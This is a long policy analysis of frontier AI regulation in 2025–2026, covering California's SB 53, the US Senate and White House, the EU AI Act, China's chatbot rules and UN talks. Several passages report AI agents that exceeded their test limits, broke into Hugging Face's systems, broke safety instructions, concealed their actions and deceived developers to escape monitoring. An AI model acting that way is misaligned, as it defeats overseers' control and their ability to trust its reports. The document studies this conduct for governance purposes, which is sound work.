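California tried to regulate frontier AI first, when its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have made developers liable if their models caused serious harm. Technology companies fought it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but he commissioned an expert report on what to do instead. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, the experts' advice on transparency and whistleblowers clearly shaped a milder bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

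SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. The research organisation Brookings calls the law the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI. It took effect 31 months after the 2023 statement. It doesn't set a safety standard, so a company can comply by following a weak plan.

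New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Nearly every large AI company does business in California, so a law there can work almost like a national one. Opponents of state rules therefore wanted Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that clause by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill also failed. Trump then signed an order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened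 to withhold some federal broadband money. Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, and neither had cancelled California's SB 53 by November 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) examined how the state should carry it out.

### What the administration reviews before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. *Congress Should Do Something*, by the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026), describes how the administration then changed course. For months officials had dismissed worries about national security and concentrated on overriding state laws, but after the announcement they began to draft a system for examining models.

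The first draft of Trump's order gave the government 90 days with a model before its release, and The Next Web reports that this review would have been mandatory. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he feared the order "could dull America's edge". The version he signed on 2 June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days, and Tom's Hardware notes that it does not require a licence or any other clearance.

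Under the order, security agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), write a classified benchmark to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. A developer can then submit such a model up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the agencies choose together, according to the congressional newspaper Roll Call (2026). Some companies had already let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the new system "voluntary in form" but considers it the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release.

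CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that by July the administration had gone beyond testing and was deciding which organisations could use new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that decision themselves. OpenAI had also restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

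It is hard to tell whether this amounts to licensing, because the detailed framework is secret. The administration finished it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret a month later, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval for each release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

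The official's denial and these descriptions can both be accurate. A company that depends on government contracts and goodwill may wait until officials are satisfied even though no law requires it to. In practice, the administration examines the strongest models before release, influences who gets them first, and has persuaded at least one company to hold back a model. There is no public evidence that it could lawfully stop a company that refused to cooperate.

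The government set up this system quickly. Trump signed the June order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and officials can revise the framework without Congress. But the system scores badly on enforcement, and a new president could abolish it as easily as Trump abolished Biden's order. Secrecy is another weakness. A company that gives way to an informal request lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that normally come with a formal licence, and nobody outside can check whether officials treat its rivals the same way.

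### The executives ask for rules

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond the limits of their tests. By mid-September, some industry leaders were calling for regulation and some for a slowdown. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, said the leaders' warnings were meeting "political intransigence" in Washington.

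An executive who believes AI is moving too fast has a good reason to ask for a law. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. A government rule can slow them all at once. But an established company may also want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and it risks little by publicly asking for regulation that Congress is unlikely to pass.

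In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and from 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. These pauses show that a company can halt work much faster than a government can legislate, but they were brief. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the second pause, of eleven days, lasted about a tenth of a doubling. Other companies were also free to continue.

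Members of Congress from both parties also wanted to act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators were negotiating a broader bill. A draft would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps against harm (a "duty of care"), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

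### 29 September 2026

The White House and the Senate both dealt with AI on 29 September, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53. That morning, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the November election.

On the Senate floor, the Democrat Mark Warner asked his colleagues to pass a new bill that did not yet have a number. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate's commerce committee, objected, which ended the attempt.

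According to Roll Call, Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also insisted that any federal standard deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was working with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, on a bill about catastrophic risks.

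After Trump had lunch with technology executives, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. A reporter asked Trump why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, and he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

Later that day the White House released an accord that Trump had signed with the heads of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the steps in the accord as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary and originally had no deadlines, but it allowed that it might "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

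Trump also signed an executive order that day to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, so the new name blurs a distinction that a future safety law might need. The order may have more effect through a clause that gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Some agencies were still writing "AI" on 6 December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

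### Why one senator could stop the bill

The Senate normally needs days or weeks to pass a disputed bill. Its leaders must make time for it, and opponents can keep debating until 60 of the 100 senators vote to stop them. The bill itself then needs a simple majority to pass.

Unanimous consent lets the Senate skip all of this. A senator asks the chamber to pass a bill at once, and the presiding officer asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the bill passes without a recorded vote. A single objection blocks the request, and the objector need not give a reason. The Senate passes most of its uncontroversial bills this way because it doesn't have time to debate them all.

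Any senator can block a request for unanimous consent, so a blocked request is very weak evidence of what the Senate wants. The bill may have the support of 99 senators or of only one. A lost vote is stronger evidence, because it means that at least 41 senators refused to end debate or that at least half of those voting refused to pass the bill. After a blocked request, the sponsor can still make the same request the next day, or leaders can schedule a normal vote.

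Senators sometimes make a request they expect to fail so that an opponent has to object in public. Warner was asking for a new regulator with broad powers, in a bill that no committee had examined, so a refusal was likely whatever the Senate thought of AI. Party loyalty doesn't explain every refusal either. Senator Rand Paul had earlier blocked a bill from a fellow Republican, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, in the same way.

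Even if Cruz had not objected, the bill would still have needed the approval of the House, whose Speaker was that afternoon promising no legislation, and of Trump, who was signing a voluntary accord instead.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Two other officials, Emil Michael of the defence department and Scott Kupor, also led it. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

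At that first meeting, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and control over models. Michael would build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. The leaders told companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". But the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", so the threat carries no stated penalty.

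On 3 December the task force and the six companies added deadlines to the accord. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls are meant to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways", according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance.

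These deadlines are short, but the pledges require little. The end of December is 93 days after the signing of the accord. A capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows 1.8-fold in that period, far less than it would in the time Congress takes to pass an ordinary law. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The pledges are also voluntary, so none counts as a binding rule, and the federal response lag keeps growing.

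### Three bills and an eighteen-month wait

The bills in Congress grew stronger over the same months. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. The draft would have covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, which partly answers the fear that regulation would crush small rivals. Its definition of a reportable safety incident did not require harm, whereas the state laws often require actual injury or loss. But it left out a case that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

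Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with sponsors from both parties. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, the bill would override new state laws only on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The bill would also let the government suspend a model's development or use.

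By December there were three serious proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
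| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval of each model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards |

Trahan sponsored the revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, though the two were still talking. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, was the only one of the three with support from both parties.

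Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs go into them, and require human oversight of AI research. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, which might start an intelligence explosion.

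Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The lag formula gives

2^(18/3.6) = 2^5 = 32

so a capability that doubles every 3.6 months would double five times while the Act waited to take effect. If the longest time horizon was 27 hours when the Act passed, it would be 864 hours, about five months of full-time work, when most of the rules began. A doubling time of seven months would give a factor of about 6, and one of 89 days about 71. These figures start on the day of enactment, so any time Congress spent on passing the Act would make them larger.

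Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because a regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards before it can inspect anything, and England's early factory laws achieved little without inspectors. The draft also gives the Commerce Secretary power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but the Secretary would first have to know that a model is dangerous. Until the new testing system was running, that knowledge would have to come from the companies, their auditors, or the existing voluntary tests.

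The power to limit growth could lengthen the doubling time, d, whereas most proposals for faster government try to shorten the delay, L. If it stretched d from 3.6 months to 7.2, growth over a later 18-month delay would fall from 32-fold to less than 6-fold. Such a limit would be difficult to write into an enforceable order, because researchers still disagree about how to measure capability, and it would not bind developers in other countries.

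### The case for restraint and the case against it

The administration's most important argument is competition with China. If American companies have to wait for permission while Chinese ones do not, the United States might lose its lead without making the world any safer. Cruz describes the contest as both economic and ideological. Supporters of regulatory restraint also fear that early rules would do harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says Washington opposes state laws out of concern that overregulation would discourage AI development. A company facing different laws in many states might spend its effort on compliance without becoming safer, and a technical standard written in 2026 could be obsolete by the time it took effect.

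This worry has some basis, since an authorisation rule held up American COVID-19 tests in February 2020. The evidence about AI is also changing quickly, and officials can adjust a voluntary framework as they learn.

Critics reply that a voluntary framework fails when a company has the most to gain by ignoring it. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching some of the largest stock market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. They also wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states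 could exceed.

Others object to how the administration makes its decisions. In August, lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it.

The argument about China is stronger against some rules than others. A company could lose its lead during a long wait for approval, but publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident takes little time. The administration has weakened its argument by asking for 30 days to review each powerful model. It evidently believes the United States can do some review and still win the race, and a published, enforceable version of the same review need not take longer. The case against regulating is more convincing for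 detailed technical standards, which nobody yet knows how to write well.

### Dysfunction or disagreement

Warner's account of the Senate sounds like a clear example of political dysfunction. He said he had met no member of either party who thought Congress could stand still. In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none had reached the floor. Polls showed that the public was worried, and the regulated companies were asking for rules.

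But people who all want action can want incompatible actions. Suppose Congress can pass no law, pass safety rules that leave state laws in place, or pass the same rules and override state laws. One group of senators prefers the rules without an override, but would rather have no federal law than lose the state laws. Another group prefers the rules with an override, but would rather have no federal law than add a federal layer to fifty states' laws. Every senator in both groups can truthfully say that Congress should pass safety rules, but if both groups must agree, neither version can pass because one group would prefer no law.

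The actual positions were close to this. Cruz said that federal standards must address state laws, while the coalition told senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The history of the FRONTIER Act also fits. Its sponsors narrowed the override in July, and when Trahan dropped the override in December, Obernolte was no longer a sponsor. He may have withdrawn for other reasons, but the bill had moved towards one side's terms and lost its leading supporter on the other. The parties also disagreed about who should hold the new powers, as Cruz's preference for judges shows.

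For the Senate, then, disagreement explains the failure better than dysfunction does. The House is harder to judge because the Speaker largely controls which bills reach the floor. He can hold back a bill that most members would support, which would be dysfunction in the strict sense. A majority can overrule him with a discharge petition, but 218 members have to sign it for a particular bill, so general agreement that something must be done is not enough. Neither chamber had voted on a comprehensive frontier AI bill, so nobody knows whether a majority existed for one. The clearest recorded vote is the Senate's 99 to 1 in 2025, which showed that almost no senator would suspend state AI laws for ten years without replacing them.

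Rigidity explains less, because the administration abandoned its hands-off position on testing within two months of the Mythos announcement, and by December the leading bills no longer included an override that had been considered essential in earlier bills. The White House and the House leadership still refused to make any of it compulsory.

A disaster could change that quickly, as the pandemic did for economic relief in its first weeks. Schatz said that if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. Without one, the next opportunity comes in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress and can schedule votes on bills like these. They will still need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

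## The European Union, China and the United Nations on AI

Many people in Congress have the power to stop a bill, so its failure to pass a law on frontier AI could be a peculiarly American problem. Other governments are a useful comparison because their institutions are so different. China's leaders face almost no formal opposition. The European Union (EU) needs a majority in its parliament and the support of most of its 27 national governments, but no single country can block an ordinary law. In the United Nations arms talks in Geneva, every participating country has a veto. Tsebelis's theory suggests that China would act first, the EU later and the countries in Geneva last, if at all. The actual order was the same, though they were not all trying to solve the same problem.

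### How ChatGPT changed the European law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. This made sense for software with a single purpose but suited ChatGPT badly, because users could ask the same model to screen job applicants or write poems.

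The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted it, partly to protect European start-ups, and asked for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The three represented enough people but needed a fourth government. In February 2024 all 27 governments approved a compromise that kept the chapter and reserved its heaviest duties for the most powerful models.

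The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but almost none of its duties began that day. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), its bans on certain AI practices applied from February 2025 and its chapter on general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine the developers of those models only in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

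### The postponement

The rules for high-risk uses ran into trouble because nobody had written the technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. Without one, it has to guess how accurate or well documented its system must be. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

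In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council and the Parliament adopted on 29 May 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The last parts of the Act will therefore apply more than seven years after the Commission proposed it.

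Other duties went ahead. From August 2026, companies had to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot, as Clancy (2026) noted in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. The amendment also eased the burden on smaller organisations and extended the bans to AI that produces intimate deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material, according to *EU AI Act implementation* by ALFIE, a European research project. The new bans applied from 2 December 2026, about six months after adoption, so the EU can act fairly quickly on a narrow harm that nobody defends.

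The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the amendment a missed opportunity. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the high-risk rules are too demanding, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only delay the rules. Supporters of the original rules could also object to the delay, because people will go on applying for jobs and loans without the protection the Act was meant to provide.

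The postponement looks more like a revision than a reversal. The legislature that passed the Act changed it openly, for a reason anyone could check. Lawmakers had made their mistake earlier, by setting dates for rules before the technical content of those rules existed. The amendment did not change the dates for general-purpose models, so the delay has little bearing on frontier AI.

### Counting computation

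The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means that their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's executive order. A developer can estimate the total in advance with the formula

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that it processes in training. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. With half as many parameters it would need 6 × 10^24 and fall below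 it.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that the model is less dangerous than its size suggests. Unless that argument succeeds, it must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The great advantage of counting operations is that a company knows the total before training begins, whereas it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. But the count is only a proxy for what a model can do, and better training techniques have weakened the connection by getting the same ability from less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a model that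 needed 10^25 operations when the AI Act entered into force would need about 9 × 10^23 by December 2026, far below the threshold. Later estimates of the pace are higher.

Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Much recent progress comes from computation after training, which does not count towards the threshold. A model that reasons longer about a problem, or works alongside many copies of itself, can do things that it could not do in a single quick answer.

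The threshold also covers more models each year. Epoch AI counted more than thirty above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, many of them no longer near the frontier. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better techniques would cover even more ordinary models, while raising it would miss capable models trained with less compute, so no single number solves both problems.

The drafters foresaw some of this and let the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law unless the Parliament or the Council objects, much like the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure. The threshold is therefore a defensible way to decide which models to examine first, as long as officials also examine some of the models below it.

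### China's quick rules for chatbots

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. It and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August, four months after the draft. The EU took 52 months to get from the Commission's proposal to the first duties for general-purpose models.

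The Interim Measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that incites subversion or damages national unity. They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. A technical standard from February 2024 gives an idea of what this involves. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and answer at least 95% of those on another, which includes Chinese politics and history, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss these subjects. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

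Having few veto players clearly helped China, since no opposition party or independent court could hold up the Interim Measures. But American executive orders are a fairer comparison, because the Chinese rules also came from the executive and needed no legislative vote. Biden's order came five months after the companies' warning. China's system also made its rules more durable, since no rival could take office and cancel them.

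China also had a head start because it had regulated recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and synthetic media from January 2023, so officials could adapt a registration system they already ran. The best argument for the Chinese approach is that a regulator that writes a narrow rule for each new product, and another when the product changes, can correct its mistakes sooner than one that tries to cover everything in a single law. The Interim Measures also improved between the draft and the final version. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee, while the final text calls for companies to take effective steps to make it more accurate.

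China has not always acted quickly, however. Its rules requiring labels on AI-generated content were published in draft in September 2024 and took effect on 1 September 2025. They require one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata, which platforms must check. A general AI law has moved more slowly. It was on the government's legislative plan in 2023 but was no longer there by 2025. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). A government with few veto players can still fail to act when its leaders have not decided what they want, or when they put economic growth first.

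### What the Chinese rules leave out

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt models that a company develops and uses internally, and most use of AI to improve AI would be internal. Their tests focus much more on what a chatbot tells people than on whether an agent would evade its operators. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a clause on monitoring AI risks, but the clause sets no detailed duties for developers.

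Official Chinese opinion may be changing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

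An essay in a journal like *Qiushi* signals to Chinese officials which concerns they may safely act on, though it is not binding. It also weakens the argument, common in Washington, that American restraint would be pointless because China does not take these risks seriously. The argument still has some force, because a government can fear a technology and race to build it anyway, as the Soviet and American governments did with nuclear weapons.

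### The UN's scientific panel

Neither European nor Chinese law can control what happens in an American laboratory whose models never reach their markets. International action has to cover such cases, but so far it has produced more knowledge than binding rules. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members. The panel publishes reports on non-military AI but may not recommend particular policies. The Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 over American objections.

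Ten months after the Assembly created it, the panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to the report, the complexity of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four to seven months (The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, 2026). Like Collingridge, the panel warned that clear evidence may come too late to act on (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

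That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 21 September, the panel announced its findings on the break-in in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long thought that a loss of control would require a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that all three had come together in a real system. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

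The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. It found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents, or that today's safeguards would work against agents able to understand and plan around them. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because one company's failure could spread across borders.

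This was quick for an international body, and it gives countries without AI laboratories an assessment that neither the companies nor the great powers wrote. The difficulty is that the AI panel reports to an annual discussion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and has no limits to tighten. The ozone treaty's expert panels, by contrast, reported to governments that could tighten a binding limit within about a year.

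### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier AI companies without needing anyone else's consent. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. After the first visit, specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how much the new channels for consultation would achieve.

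The governments were more specific at the September summit, where they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

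The channel also took time to build. On 11 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was still hoping to set it up with China, along with an exchange of methods for testing models, according to ifeng (2026). Eight days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

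Afterwards Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but his wording left the scope unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying the principle to "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, ruling out autonomy only for "major military actions". A defensive system that shoots down missiles without waiting for an operator might violate the first version but comply with the second. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

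The understanding would be hard to verify because nobody can tell from outside whether an officer approved a strike or a program ordered it, whereas governments could detect forbidden nuclear tests from abroad. It therefore depends on trust between governments that have little trust in each other. Earlier the same week, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips.

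These talks are still useful because a government that detects a runaway AI agent attacking its networks may suspect a deliberate attack, and a phone call could prevent retaliation. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the working groups important for that reason, although the summit brought no major breakthrough. A channel for incidents also doesn't require either side to give up any capability, which is probably why the two sides could agree on one.

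### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. In 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, decided to discuss such systems. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They last agreed on new limits for a type of weapon in 1996.

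Countries met for UN talks in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. In October, 50 countries had asked for a strict timetable, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The United States largely preferred to let each country control its own weapons under the existing laws of war.

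*UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that most members wanted a mandate for a binding treaty, but an all-night session ending on 21 November failed to overcome Russian objections. Members instead gave experts two years to draw up rules "by consensus", without deciding whether the rules would be legally binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the outcome more mildly. Both descriptions are fair, because governments have agreed to start writing rules after 13 years of discussion, but any of them can still reject what the experts write.

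The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are the clearest case of gridlock in the international response to AI, because a large majority of governments knew what they wanted and could not get it. They could instead negotiate a treaty among themselves, as governments that lost patience with consensus did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties bind their members and have discouraged some other countries from using the weapons, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The case for staying in Geneva is that only a text those three accept would restrain the largest armies. The convention under which the talks are held banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. That ban succeeded partly because few generals wanted the weapon, whereas autonomous weapons are already in demand.

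### Speed depends on the question

| | European Union | China | International talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First binding rule for general-purpose or generative AI | August 2025 | August 2023 | None by December 2026 |
| Time since ChatGPT's release | 32 months | 8½ months | 48 months so far |
| Main aim | Safety and individual rights | Control of public content | Shared evidence and fewer misunderstandings |
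| Enforcement | Fines, since August 2026 | Registration before launch, penalties afterwards | None |
| Revision | Commission can adjust thresholds; other changes need a vote | Agencies issue new rules | Mostly by consensus |

China is far ahead if the lag is measured from the release of ChatGPT, but the order changes if it is measured from the statement on extinction that the heads of the leading AI companies signed in May 2023. The EU's duties for the most powerful models, which include assessing the risk of losing control of them, took effect 26 months after that statement, and California's law took effect after 31 months. China does not yet have a real rule by this measure, because its chatbot rules do not address the warning in any detail and the general clause in its Cybersecurity Law is too vague to count as one. Europe's lead over California is also smaller than it looks, because California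 could impose fines from January 2026 and the Commission could not until August that year.

Delay therefore occurs outside the United States too, but its causes differ. In Europe, agreement came fairly steadily, but the technical work fell behind. China's leaders had the power to act on catastrophic risks but first used it to control content that threatened their own position. Formal vetoes explain the result in Geneva much better than the results in Europe or China.

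The European approach has the strongest claim to being enforceable without arbitrary power. A company can read the AI Act, challenge a fine in court and see whether its rivals face the same duties. It can do none of these things under the secret American framework, and cannot do them to the same degree under Chinese registration. The AI Act also applies to American companies that sell in Europe. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply with it, but Meta refused. Europe lacks a frontier industry of its own, so a company that found the rules intolerable could withhold its best models from European customers and go on developing them elsewhere.

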